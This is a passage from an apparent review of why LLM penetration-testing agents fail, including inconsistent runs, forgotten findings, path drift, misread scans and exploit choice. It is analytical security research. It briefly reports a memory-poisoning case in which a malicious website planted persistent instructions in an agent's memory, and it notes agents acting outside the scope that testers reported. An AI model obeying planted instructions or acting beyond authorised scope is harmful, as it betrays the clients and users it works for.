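The same pattern appears in a related task, searching code for vulnerabilities. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used an agent to scan one version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings. On average, three runs found 75.8% of what all ten reported, and five runs found 85.7%. The ten runs together reported four of five vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed, but a typical run reported only one. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated its tests three times, and no model gave consistent results,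 although Gemini came close.

Happe and Cito's review of the field describes a gap between capability and reliability. Models know enough to break into systems, but the same agent finds different vulnerabilities each time it runs against the same test network. Repeated runs are the obvious remedy, but they take more time and money, and in a covert test each additional run may alert the defenders. At the 8% success rate of Heelan's search for a Linux kernel flaw, a tester would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and would then have to pick out the correct answer from the wrong ones.

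Mehta found some evidence that more variety between runs predicts more errors. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the model followed at most two distinct sequences in ten runs, but only 41% to 65% where it followed four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both more variety and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship weakened but remained for three of the four models.

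*Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated runs by coding agents on the number of steps they took, the commands they used and the code they submitted. Variation in the number of steps correlated only weakly with variation in the commands (0.14) and had no positive correlation with variation in the submitted code. An agent that always takes about the same number of steps may therefore still be doing something different each time.

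### Mistakes that recur in separate runs

Runs can differ in most of their steps and still go wrong in the same way. Yu and colleagues ran each system three times on every task. They label a trace with "cross-session repeated mistakes" when the system returns to an approach that had already failed in another run of the same task. In one example, EnIGMA attacked the wrong page of a website on its second run and the same page again on its third.

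Yu and colleagues found that about 104 of the 291 failed traces (35.7%) repeated an earlier attempt. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 on the first 60 traces. The true rate of repetition may be higher, because a first attempt has no earlier attempt to repeat. If the annotators applied the label only to second and third attempts, roughly half of the failed traces from those attempts received it.

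Yu and colleagues interpret these repetitions as a weakness of memory, because the systems do not turn past failures into constraints on later attempts. But their paper also describes the three runs as independent. PentestGPT and EnIGMA keep their memory in the context window, which starts afresh with each run, so they could not have used failures from earlier runs. PentestAgent keeps external notes, which could in principle survive from one run to the next, but its rates of 37.0% with GPT-4.1 and 29.3% with GPT-5.1 are close to EnIGMA's 29.8% and 31.2%. If any notes carried over, they made no visible difference.

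A simpler explanation is that the same model has the same mistaken associations in every run. If it associates a vulnerability with the wrong page, it will probably choose that page whenever it is given the same task, even if the other steps vary. If it made this choice 70% of the time, at least two of three independent runs would make the same mistake 78% of the time, even with no communication between them.

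Mehta's experiment supports this explanation, because each run began with a fresh call to the model and the tools kept no record of earlier runs. Each model was still consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, meaning that it followed at most two sequences in ten runs and its most common answer was incorrect. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the runs share. Consistently wrong questions accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but 25% of Llama's, so a more consistent model can also repeat its mistakes more consistently.

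A note from the first run might well stop the second from attacking the same wrong page, and Yu and colleagues recommend that systems carry such experience forward. Even if a note helped, that would not mean the lack of one caused the original mistake. To measure how much memory helps, researchers could give some second attempts a record of the first failure and withhold it from others. They would also have to check that the runs were otherwise separate, which is easy to get wrong. In Erdem's experiment, one scanning tool kept its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs reused them. Erdem estimates that this saved no more than 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of turns.

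Retrying a task helps less when an agent repeats its mistakes. PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, the most successful combination that Yu and colleagues tested, succeeded in 31.7% of its runs. If every run had had that chance of success on every task, all three attempts would have failed on about 32% of the tasks, but they failed on half.

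## Incoherent plans and lost information

An agent can make a sensible choice at every step of a run and still carry out an incoherent attack. If its record of the run has lost an important finding or contains a mistake, choices that are reasonable given that record may not advance the attack.

On the practice machine described earlier, a summary may omit the password that the agent needs to log in. The agent may instead record the password as belonging to the website, try it there once and conclude that it is useless. Or it may record both the password and the login service correctly but never try the password on that service.

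### Lost findings and unlinked stages

Deng and colleagues attributed 18% of their 200 failed traces to context forgetting. In a typical case, the agent finds login details during reconnaissance but no longer has them when the attack begins, so it has to search for them again or fails to log in. They attributed another 12% to the agent completing individual stages but never combining the results into one attack. Together, the two problems account for 30% of the failures and about half of those the team classed as complexity barriers.

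The two labels are hard to separate. Deng and colleagues say failures to link stages result partly from forgetting and other planning problems, but they gave each trace only one label. If an agent forgot a password and therefore never reached the next machine, the run could count as either. So the combined 30% is probably more reliable than the two separate figures.

The audit by Yu and colleagues can't confirm these figures. None of its nine causes of failure covers forgetting useful information; the closest is forgetting that an approach has already failed. Each task also involved one vulnerability on one target, so the agents had few findings to carry from stage to stage.

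### Putting the steps in order

An agent can also fail to link stages even when it has forgotten nothing. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 12 deliberately vulnerable web targets, most of which require several chained steps. It tested each stage separately and gave the model the correct output of the previous stage, which human experts had prepared, so that earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

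In the test of decision-making, the model received a description of the target, a list of its weaknesses and the results of any earlier steps. It then rated each weakness from 0 to 4 according to how useful it would be to exploit next. Everything it needed was in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the ratings with those of the experts:

*P* = *ρ* × *J*

Here *ρ* measures how closely the model's ranking of all the weaknesses matches the experts' ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. *J* is the number of weaknesses that both the model and the experts rank first, divided by the number that either ranks first. If the experts rank one weakness first, and the model ranks that weakness and two others joint first, *J* is 1/3. If *ρ* is 0.75, the model then scores 0.25.

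The nine models' average score was also 0.25, and the best model, Qwen-Max, reached only 0.34. Ranking the weaknesses by a standard severity rating, which ignores how far the attack has progressed, scored 0.245. Ambiguity in the task doesn't explain the low scores, because the experts agreed almost perfectly before discussing their ratings.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the cause was judging each weakness separately. A model would typically set a broad goal, such as running its own code on the target, and rate each weakness by how much it would contribute to that goal. It overlooked that one weakness might be out of reach until the agent had exploited another. In one scenario, the experts knew that they had to get into the application before they could exploit a more serious flaw behind the login page. GPT-4o missed this dependency, so although its individual ratings made sense,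 they did not produce a workable order of attack.

### Weaknesses attached to the wrong component

A plan can also start from a false premise. Yu and colleagues found that in 42.6% of failed runs (124 of 291), the system attributed the vulnerability to the wrong part of the target. It might choose the wrong page or program, or wrongly assume the attack required a login. That rate is surprisingly high given that every task named the vulnerability by its catalogue number.

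In one run, the number referred to a flaw in a network-monitoring program, but EnIGMA, running on GPT-4.1, misidentified it as a flaw in a database administration tool and repeatedly looked for that tool's pages on the target. This would have been a sensible first step if the target had been running the tool.

Models make a related mistake when they have to find the weaknesses themselves. In one target that Yang and colleagues built, a reporting application ran on top of a widely used software framework. Most models searched the framework for weaknesses and overlooked well-documented ones in the application. Across all 12 targets, only 39% of the weaknesses the models listed were on the experts' list, and the models found 45% of the weaknesses on that list.

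Sometimes a model rejects a weakness that applies to the target. The next test in PentestEval asked models to remove weaknesses that did not fit the target, and about half of the errors came from misreading version numbers. For example, a model judged that version 5.0.20 fell outside a range from 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but answered correctly when it was written in words. After such an error, the agent has no reason to return to the weakness, because it has recorded that the weakness does not apply.

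### Path drift

An agent that starts on the right attack path may still wander off it. Yu and colleagues found path drift, in which the system moves to irrelevant or unpromising work, in 56.0% of failed runs (163 of 291). In one example, several of EnIGMA's requests to the target timed out. The agent began to check its connection and guess which protocol the target used, and it never returned to the vulnerability it was supposed to exploit. A human tester would also check the connection after a timeout, but would probably remember to return to the exploit afterward.

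One might expect drift to follow from attaching the vulnerability to the wrong component, since an agent on a false trail has little to find there. Combining the results for both backbone models gives a different picture:

| System | Failed runs | Vulnerability attached to the wrong component | Path drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 101 | 51% | 50% |
| PentestAgent | 95 | 41% | 28% |
| EnIGMA | 95 | 35% | 89% |

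EnIGMA made false starts least often but drifted most often, so false starts can't explain the differences in drift between the systems. Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA's interactive workflow leads it to keep refining an approach that isn't working. In about three quarters of all runs that drifted, the agent also repeated steps that had already failed.

The table also gives reason to doubt that agents drift because they lack a written plan. PentestGPT maintains a tree of tasks and marks each as finished or unfinished, yet it drifted in half of its failed runs. PentestAgent, which plans one step at a time, drifted much less. A written plan helps only if the model follows it, and nothing in PentestGPT forces the model to do so. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the systems differ in many other ways and agents have more opportunities to drift in longer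 runs.

The path drift label records an agent's behaviour but not its cause. An agent that has lost the password it needs will also turn to less promising work, so a trace that Deng and colleagues would label context forgetting might count as path drift in the later audit. Annotators agreed well on which traces showed drift, with a kappa of 0.83 on the first 60, but this doesn't establish why the agents drifted.

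### A calculation of memory loss

Noumi and colleagues became interested in lost information after their testing platform, Inspectra, produced a report that contradicted itself. The last section summarised findings that did not match evidence from three phases earlier, and it described files the agent had never opened. The platform had not crashed or raised an error. The developers concluded that one long session had filled the context window and pushed out the early evidence. A model can't detect such a loss, because nothing left in its context distinguishes lost material from material that never existed.

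They turned this explanation into a simple model. Let *W* be the size of the context window and *w*₀ the space that instructions and tool descriptions permanently occupy. If each phase of the test adds *δ* tokens, the number of phases that fit is

*N* = (*W* − *w*₀) / *δ*

In this example, the context window holds 200,000 tokens and the fixed material takes 12,000, which leaves 188,000 for the phases. Each phase adds 28,000 tokens, so six phases fit, taking up 168,000. A seventh would bring the phases to 196,000 tokens, which exceeds the available space, so part of the first phase must be dropped.

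From then on, the window holds at most six complete phases. After ten phases the agent still has 60% of them, and after twenty it has 30%. It loses the oldest material first, including the reconnaissance.

This is a prediction, not a measurement. The example assumes that every phase produces the same amount of text and that the scaffold deletes the oldest text first and never shortens anything. A single long scan could fill the window much sooner, while a scaffold that trims its output could postpone the problem. The example can also overstate how much information the agent has available, because it counts every finding in the window, even those the language model overlooks.

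Replacing each phase's 28,000 tokens with a 1,500-token summary extends the limit to 125 phases. But the scaffold loses more information each time it summarises its own summaries. Noumi and colleagues consider a case in which each round preserves 85% of the important facts. About 52% (0.85⁴) of the facts from the first batch of material remain by the fifth batch, and about 23% by the tenth.

These percentages are also predictions, based on the assumption that every fact is equally likely to be kept. A summariser will probably identify a password as important. It is more likely to drop an unremarkable line, such as the name of a second machine, that becomes useful only after a later discovery. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend storing essential facts separately and giving the model their exact text each time.

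### How far larger windows help

Noumi and colleagues report that larger windows helped them far less than they expected. According to the formula, a larger window helps roughly in proportion to its size. A million-token window would hold 35 phases of 28,000 tokens, enough for many tests to finish before anything drops out. They explain that a larger target produces more raw output, which increases *δ*.

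This explanation is incomplete, because for a given target, doubling the window slightly more than doubles the number of phases that fit. A larger window would help less than expected only if the developers also chose larger targets or the models used the extra space poorly.

Deng and colleagues found evidence that models use the information in their context windows poorly. They wrote 50 short tasks based on a GOAD network, each with one clear answer, such as extracting a password from earlier output and trying it. They padded the record with realistic scan results and session histories to fill between 10% and 90% of the window, and ran every version three times on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

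Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full, even though the scaffold had deleted nothing. Of the errors beyond the 40% point, 42% involved ignoring relevant information from earlier in the record, 31% involved inventing tool output, and 27% were plausible but incorrect commands.

If accuracy starts to fall when the window is 40% full, the agent in the example above would start to miss things long before it ran out of space. In a window of 200,000 tokens, the decline would begin at 80,000. After the 12,000 fixed tokens, only two complete phases would fit before that point, instead of six. Larger windows would still help in proportion, and a million-token window would fit 13 phases before the decline.

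This assumes that the threshold is a fixed share of the window. The three models' windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens, so 40% meant about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer.

Larger context windows also don't prevent mistakes unrelated to memory. The models in PentestEval put the steps in the wrong order even with the complete list of weaknesses in context. EnIGMA attributed a vulnerability to the wrong program near the start of its run, when there was little earlier information to lose.

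### Information that goes out of date

An agent may rely on information that is no longer true, such as a password that an administrator has changed, a session that has expired, or a network route that has closed. This information is outdated rather than missing, so a larger context window would only preserve it for longer.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a systematic review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents often lose track of machines, accounts, login details, sessions and routes when an attack moves from one stage to the next. Agents continue to rely on outdated information or file information under the wrong machine or account, then pass these errors on to other tools and agents. The reviewers trace most failures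 in lateral movement to an outdated picture of the network.

To organise the studies, the reviewers developed a seven-stage framework called the Autonomous Penetration Intelligence Stack. In the first four stages, the agent gathers information about the target, its weaknesses and possible exploits. The other three are privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence, which means keeping access to a machine after breaking in. Two further layers run through all the stages, one for decisions and cooperation between agents and one for how the attack appears to defenders. The reviewers derived the framework from the literature and have not tested it as a working system.

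They also recommend that an agent record where it found each password or key, who it belongs to, which target it may be used on and when it expires. This would address misfiling as well as staleness, because a password without an owner or a target is easy to try in the wrong place. But long-term notes carry their own risk. Markovic describes one study in the review in which a malicious website planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and the instructions carried over into later sessions on other sites.

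The review is broad enough to be good evidence that these failures recur across many systems. It is weaker evidence of how often they decide a run's outcome, because the underlying studies define and count failures differently. The problem is not inevitable, since Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks.

### What a 31% success rate shows

The reviewers cite PentestEval as evidence that agents can handle separate stages but not a whole attack. Its widely quoted end-to-end success rate of 31% applies to two automated setups, both running on GPT-4o. In one, a software agent carried out PentestGPT's suggestions in place of a person. The other was a fixed pipeline that passed the result of each stage to the next. Yang and colleagues also tested two autonomous agents, and then replaced parts of the fixed pipeline's work with the experts' correct answers. They ran each setup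 36 times, three times on each of the 12 targets.

| Setup | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with human experts | 14 | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 11 | 31% |
| Fixed pipeline | 11 | 31% |
| VulnBot | 2 | 6% |
| PentestAgent (academic system) | 1 | 3% |
| Fixed pipeline with the experts' list of weaknesses | 18 | 50% |
| Fixed pipeline with the experts' filtered list | 19 | 53% |
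| Fixed pipeline with the experts' choice of steps | 24 | 67% |

The models were also poor at the individual stages. Even with correct input, they averaged 0.25 for choosing the next step, and only 26% of the exploits they wrote had the intended effect. An agent with perfect memory would still have failed often, so the 31% figure alone doesn't show that good work gets lost between stages.

The last three rows are more informative. Correcting only the initial list of weaknesses raised the success rate from 31% to 50%. Many of the original failures therefore began with an early mistake that the later stages could not repair. Providing the experts' choice of steps raised the rate to 67%. In the remaining third of runs, the pipeline had the right steps in the right order but still could not carry them out. Each setup had 36 runs, so the difference between 50% and 53% is a single run and means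 little.

The two autonomous agents did much worse than the fixed pipeline. In the agents' failed traces, Yang and colleagues often found a high-level plan followed by improvised attempts, and little sign of how evidence had led to each decision. On one target, all the systems exploited the first weakness and received the same response, which revealed new information about the application. Only the fixed pipeline, which had a separate stage for turning evidence into a list of possible weaknesses, completed the attack in all three runs.

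This supports Deng and colleagues' diagnosis that agents often fail to connect their findings, but the two studies share four authors, so they aren't fully independent. The end-to-end results also come from a 2024 model, so they are better evidence of how early mistakes spread through an attack than of how often current agents succeed.

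## Unstable scanning and redundant preliminary steps

The weaknesses an agent lists in a target depend on what it learns during reconnaissance. Much of that information comes from scanners, programs that probe a target automatically and list what responds. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides network discovery into three steps. The agent finds the machines that are running, then the open ports on each (numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections), and then the service and operating system behind them. On a website, the agent also needs a list of the pages it can reach. If a machine or page is missing from these results, the agent can't consider it in later stages.

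The language model has to choose what to scan and interpret the results. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), an evaluation of penetration-testing agents, describes this as picking out the relevant ports from long outputs and avoiding scans for facts the agent already has. Agents mainly fail by changing a scan's scope without reason, misreading its output, overlooking a relevant line in a long result, or repeating completed work. Repetition mostly wastes time, while the other faults leave the agent with false or incomplete information about the target.

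### Scans that change in scope

The scope of a scan is the set of machines, ports or pages it covers. It should change when the agent learns something, such as the existence of a second network. The evidence that agents also change it for no reason is mostly anecdotal. The two Inspectra customers who got different numbers of findings from unchanged code are one example, but the agent may have either examined different files or judged the same files differently. Erdem's 400 runs are a much larger sample, but their stage labels don't record what each scan covered. *Beyond Automation* (2026), which examines how human testers use language models, lists actions outside the agreed scope among the problems that testers reported. Such actions are more serious than an inconsistent scan because the client hasn't authorised them.

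Noumi and colleagues propose a measure that could provide firmer evidence, although they intend it to show how far a system acts on what it observes:

α = *I*(*P*; *O*) / *H*(*P*)

*H*(*P*) is the entropy of the agent's plans, which measures how much its sequences of actions vary. *I*(*P*; *O*) is the part of that variation explained by the agent's observations. The suggested way to estimate α is to compare repeated runs on one target with runs on different targets. Suppose the entropy is 3 bits across many targets but only 1 bit across repeated runs on the same target. Differences between targets then explain 2 of the 3 bits, so α is about 0.67, and the remaining third is variation that the target doesn't explain. An agent that always runs the same scans scores zero by definition, so a low value can indicate either erratic scanning or a rigid routine.

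An agent can also scan with a consistent scope that is too narrow. Örsdemir and colleagues simulated networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines and gave the agent ten minutes to map each. When it scanned one machine at a time, a simulated frontier model found every open port on the smallest network, 52% on the middle one and 5% on the largest. When it scanned machines in batches, it found every open port on all three. The researchers assumed this model's speed and accuracy instead of measuring them, so the exact percentages mean little. But even an idealised planner scanning one machine at a time would have needed 1,713 seconds for the largest network, nearly three times the limit, so an agent can miss most of a network even if it always chooses well which machine to scan next.

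### Misread output and failed scans

The first large study of these failures, *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), predates most autonomous agents. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 subtasks based on walkthroughs (standard written solutions). A human expert carried out each model's instructions exactly, even when they contained obvious errors, and reported the results back.

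A step counted as unnecessary if it was not in the walkthrough. The four most common types were guessing passwords by brute force (235 steps), trying known vulnerabilities (81), and two kinds of injection attack, in which the tester hides instructions in the input to a program (88 together). These are attempts to break in, not scans, so the counts are weak evidence of redundant reconnaissance. The definition is also harsh. A walkthrough contains only what worked, so a careful tester's check of a plausible weakness counts as unnecessary if it rules the weakness out. According to the study, human testers often prioritise the same techniques, and the hardest machines contain services that look vulnerable but aren't.

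The study also lists causes of failure for 195 trials. Misread scan output accounts for 40 entries (18 for Bard, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4). The six causes add up to 285 entries, so some trials must have more than one entry. If each trial counts at most once under each cause, misread scans affected about 21% of the trials.

The models were better at scanning ports than at mapping websites. Each of the three completed 9 of the 12 port-scanning subtasks, one of their best results. Of the 18 website-mapping subtasks, GPT-4 completed 8 and the other two models completed 4 each. A port scan produces a short, standard list, whereas a website's pages can contain almost anything.

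Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a similar analysis in *VulnBot* before building the multi-agent system of that name. They ran two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, five times each on a set of basic security tasks, for 220 experiments. They classified the 203 failures by phase as reconnaissance, scanning or exploitation. They count port scans as reconnaissance and use "scanning" to mean searching for vulnerabilities with specialised tools, so the table below includes both phases. It combines the two models and leaves out the 78 exploitation failures.

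| Cause of failure | Reconnaissance | Scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 46 | 9 |
| Wrong command parameters | 7 | 18 |
| Failed tool | 3 | 17 |
| Misread output | 7 | 5 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 54 |

Wrong parameters and failed tools caused 65% of the failures in the scanning phase, leaving the agent without usable output. Misreading output caused only 12 of the 125 failures across the two phases (about 10%). This low share does not necessarily mean that agents have improved since 2023, because Kong and colleagues assigned each failure a single cause and used different models and tasks.

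Kong and colleagues attribute 65% of the reconnaissance failures to lost context, but some of these look more like scans with the wrong scope than forgotten findings. They explain that the models often struggled with the user's initial description of the task and, for example, did not run a comprehensive port scan. Both models could take in 128,000 tokens, and a short description at the start of a run would use little of that.

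Deng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 200 failed traces and attributed 16% of the failures to a category that combines misread output with missing knowledge. They didn't isolate misread scans.

### Overlooked results and repeated stages

*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared the finished VulnBot with the paper's own system, Intentest, and four others on web-based capture-the-flag puzzles. All the systems used DeepSeek V4 Pro as their backbone model. The reported percentages correspond to 34 puzzles, of which VulnBot solved 15.

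Wang and colleagues read VulnBot's failure logs and describe four recurring patterns:

- It declared success too early, or misjudged a successful attack as a failure.
- It confused its own machine with the target and searched for the flag on the wrong one.
- It overlooked important information in long outputs.
- It followed a rigid routine and repeated stages it had already completed.

In one run that illustrates the missed information, the flag appeared in the middle of a long list of system settings. The model wrote in its summary only that it had collected information about the settings. Although the scan had found the flag, anything that read only the summary could not tell that the puzzle was solved.

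Long scan results can also crowd other information out of the prompt. In Örsdemir and colleagues' simulation, a decoy machine that advertised 780 open ports increased the length of later prompts from 2,248 to 4,812 tokens. This exceeded the small local model's 4,096-token limit, so the scaffold had to cut part of the prompt.

VulnBot followed a rigid routine, which is almost the opposite of unstable scanning. It ran the same preset scanners on every target and tried the same type of database attack wherever a page accepted input. Its later plans included stages it had already finished. On longer tasks, it also began rechecking flags it had already obtained, which sometimes produced false alarms.

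Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 failures showed each pattern, so redundant work might have appeared in two runs or in most of them. They describe all four patterns as symptoms of unreliable memory, a diagnosis that favors their own system, Intentest, which stores verified facts in a separate graph and solved 30 of the 34 puzzles. Poor memory could explain why an agent repeats a finished stage. It explains less convincingly why an agent runs the same scanners on every target, since an agent with perfect memory could do that too.

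It is also unclear whether the redundant steps caused VulnBot to fail. Wang and colleagues argue that it did not fail for lack of budget, because failed runs averaged 32.8 rounds, below the limit of 40. But the average would be the same if 12 of the 19 failed runs had reached the limit and the other seven had stopped after about 20 rounds. In that case, repeated stages might have used up rounds that some of the 12 needed.

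An experiment on Intentest suggests that inefficient exploration doesn't always lower the final score. Without the part that recommends the next step, the system solved the same puzzles but took an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hard puzzles. In one hard puzzle, it scanned many pages that had no relevant flaw before it reached the right one. If the limit had been 20 rounds instead of 40, such detours might well have made it fail some puzzles.

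### Reconnaissance that never leads to an attack

An agent can also keep collecting new information without ever using it. Deng and colleagues found this in 12% of their failed traces, or about 24 of 200, and attribute it to the lack of any measure of when the evidence is sufficient. Human testers judge from experience when a weakness is worth trying, but an agent without such a threshold can keep listing more pages.

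Long reconnaissance is not a fault in itself. Kong and colleagues cite estimates that a human penetration test takes about ten days and that reconnaissance often takes four to six of them. Erdem's scaffold exempted reconnaissance from its rule against staying too long in one stage, so an agent could have surveyed the target until its 25 turns ran out, as long as it didn't keep repeating the same text.

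Researchers disagree about whether endless reconnaissance comes from poor memory or poor planning. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026) presents both explanations for the newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT. Its planner receives only part of the full record, including six recent observations and four recently closed tasks, so it might map the same parts of a target again because the earlier mapping is missing from its input. But PentestGPT's maintainers describe a run in which the planner kept mapping the target and never selected an attack, which they attribute to the planner dividing the work into too many small tasks.

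Lovelace and colleagues tested the memory explanation by adding notes on areas the agent had already explored. They added them to both the autonomous version, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the original version, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and had a person carry out its commands. The notes did not improve either version's results on three practice machines, and they nearly tripled the original version's reasoning time per cycle.

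This result counts against memory as the main cause, but not decisively. The autonomous version solved all three machines, and its planner never lost track of what it had already covered in a way that notes could have fixed. The trials therefore don't show whether notes would help on a target large enough to cause that problem. The original version gives better evidence for the planning explanation. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agent had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attack to try.

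*SoK* (2025), a review of security agents, is more favourable towards memory, finding that at least 60% of the best reconnaissance agents keep basic track of what they have already seen. Comparing this figure with the share of weaker agents that do the same would better show whether memory is linked to performance. Even if memory prevents repeated scans, it may not help an agent decide when to stop scanning.

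### Telling a wasted scan from a useful one

The clearest descriptions of redundant scanning come from small samples. In *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, a 2026 symposium paper from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Acosta, Nazim and colleagues recorded an agent as it broke into one machine and used it to reach another. The agent succeeded, but it sometimes repeated network scans with identical settings while the earlier results were still valid. The researchers stress that they observed a single run. They used a language model to estimate the time lost. By that estimate, the agent took about 50 minutes to reach the point of moving deeper into the network, and an efficient run would have taken 11. The gap is only a model's estimate, and it also includes repeated attacks and commands typed into the wrong program. Most of the time went on choosing and attempting attacks,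 not on reconnaissance.

Örsdemir and colleagues measured repetition on a test network of 30 simulated machines. Llama 3.1 8B, a small local model, proposed 38 actions, of which 19 repeated earlier work and only 3 were useful. Current agents use far stronger models, so this 50% repetition rate is probably close to a worst case.

Scanners that don't use language models can also repeat work. In *The Fly That Stopped*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an automated scanner in which fixed rules chose every action. It repeated an earlier combination of tool and web address in up to 51 of 60 steps. A scheduler that gave familiar actions lower priority cut this to 18, but Moutesidis doesn't claim that the scheduler helped the scanner find more vulnerabilities.

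Some repeated scans are good practice. Erdem's target ignored the probe that many scanners send first to check whether a machine is online, so an agent whose first scan found nothing had good reason to scan again with different settings. In an example from *PentestMCP* (2025), an agent scans a whole machine and then examines one service more closely. A tester should also scan again after gaining access to a new machine, which follows NIST's loop from attack back to discovery.

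Even an exact repeat can be reasonable if the agent never received the full result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that programming agents sometimes rerun a test because its output was cut short or ambiguous. Depending on the agent, between 48% and 73% of repeated tests came immediately after the previous attempt. Penetration-testing scaffolds also trim long outputs, so the trimming may be to blame for some scans that look pointless.

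Automatic counts handle these cases differently. Suppose an agent scans the practice machine from the earlier example and gets no reply. It scans again with different settings, finds both services, and examines the file store more closely. It then repeats the second scan for no reason, and only this last scan is wasted.

Moutesidis's measure counts any repeated pair of tool and address, even with different settings, so it would record three repeats in four steps. Lovelace and colleagues use a loose count and a strict one, and review by hand the cases that only the loose count includes. The loose count includes every return to something the agent has already examined, which again gives three. The strict count also requires the same objective, which would probably give two, because the closer look at the file store had a different purpose. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which targets return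 misleading evidence, identifies actions with substantially the same method, path and purpose, a description that fits only the last scan.

To identify waste, an evaluator therefore has to check what the agent knew before each repeat and whether the settings, the target, the agent's access, or the amount of output it received had changed since the earlier scan. The repeat's findings are a poor test of waste because even a pointless scan may find something by luck. A scan that finds nothing may also still rule out a possibility, and *ATOBench* counts a rejected hypothesis as progress.

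Repeated scans in separate runs should be judged differently from repeats within one run, because an agent that starts without notes from the last run has to survey the target again. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends combining the distinct vulnerabilities from several runs into one score. By that standard, a second survey of an unchanged target is worthwhile if the rest of the run finds a new vulnerability.

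## Switching exploit sources and repeating commands that do not work

Once reconnaissance has turned up a likely weakness, the agent can take an exploit for it from a public database, a testing framework or a code repository, or write its own. If the exploit fails, the agent has to decide whether to correct it, try one from another source, or leave the weakness alone. Agents sometimes replace an exploit that wasn't the problem or repeat an attempt that can't succeed. The evidence is much better for repetition than for needless switching.

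### Where agents get their exploits

Some scaffolds fix the order of sources in advance. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an academic system of the same name, different from the one in Yu and colleagues' audit, that searches in two rounds. It first uses a search engine and vulnerability databases to look up known vulnerabilities in the services it has found. It then searches code repositories for exploits, and records which software versions each one applies to and what it needs to run. A planning agent suggests exploits that fit the target's version, and an execution agent tries them in the suggested order.

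In looser scaffolds, the model makes the choice. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six recent models at capture-the-flag puzzles. Writing a script was the most common exploitation technique, making up 40% of that phase. Most of these puzzles are one-offs, so agents can rarely download a ready-made exploit. They probably use existing exploits more often when the target runs well-known software.

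Models also favour familiar attacks. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents that plan, execute and review, and tests it on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. On one hard machine, the system spent much of its effort on well-known attacks that need no prior access and never tried the unusual route that would have worked.

An attack's success can depend on where the exploit comes from. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026), Liwei Yu, Shuo Li and colleagues tested agents on 70 web targets and supplied the correct vulnerability whenever an agent failed to identify it. An agent called Hexstrike-AI exploited 43 targets using the model's own knowledge and 57 using verified exploit templates, so the templates removed about half of its 27 failures. All five agents tested on 50 of the targets improved with the templates,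 by 8 to 24 percentage points. The team prepared the templates for the experiment, so an agent searching public repositories might not find any as reliable.

Even with the templates, Hexstrike-AI failed on 13 of the 70 targets. MazeRunner's developers also found that locating an exploit is rarely the main difficulty. They examined 56 runs in which MazeRunner, PentestGPT v2 or Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did not gain full control of a machine. Their percentages correspond to two runs in which the agent could not find the information it needed and 21 in which an exploit it had downloaded or written did not work.

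### Why a failed attempt is ambiguous

A failed exploit often returns an error, an ordinary web page, or nothing. On the practice machine described earlier, a blank response from the website could have any of four causes.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Would another exploit help? |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is absent | The website already runs a corrected version | No |
| The exploit is faulty | The script has a bug, or suits a different version | Yes |
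| A prerequisite is missing | The attack works only after a login | Not until the agent logs in |
| The agent misused the tool | It gave a working script the wrong address | Not if it repeats the mistake |

A short calculation shows how little one failure should change the agent's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before any attempt, that the weakness is present, and let *s* be the chance that a given exploit works if it is. After *n* different exploits have failed independently, the probability that the weakness is present is

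*P* = *p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3. One failure lowers the probability that the weakness is real from 80% to 74%, and only after four failures does it fall below half, to 49%. An agent that gives up after one failure would usually be abandoning a real weakness.

The calculation assumes that the exploits fail for separate reasons. If the agent gives all four the same wrong address, it learns almost nothing new from the last three failures. The same is true if it runs one exploit four times without changing anything, unless the result can vary by chance, as it can on an unreliable network.

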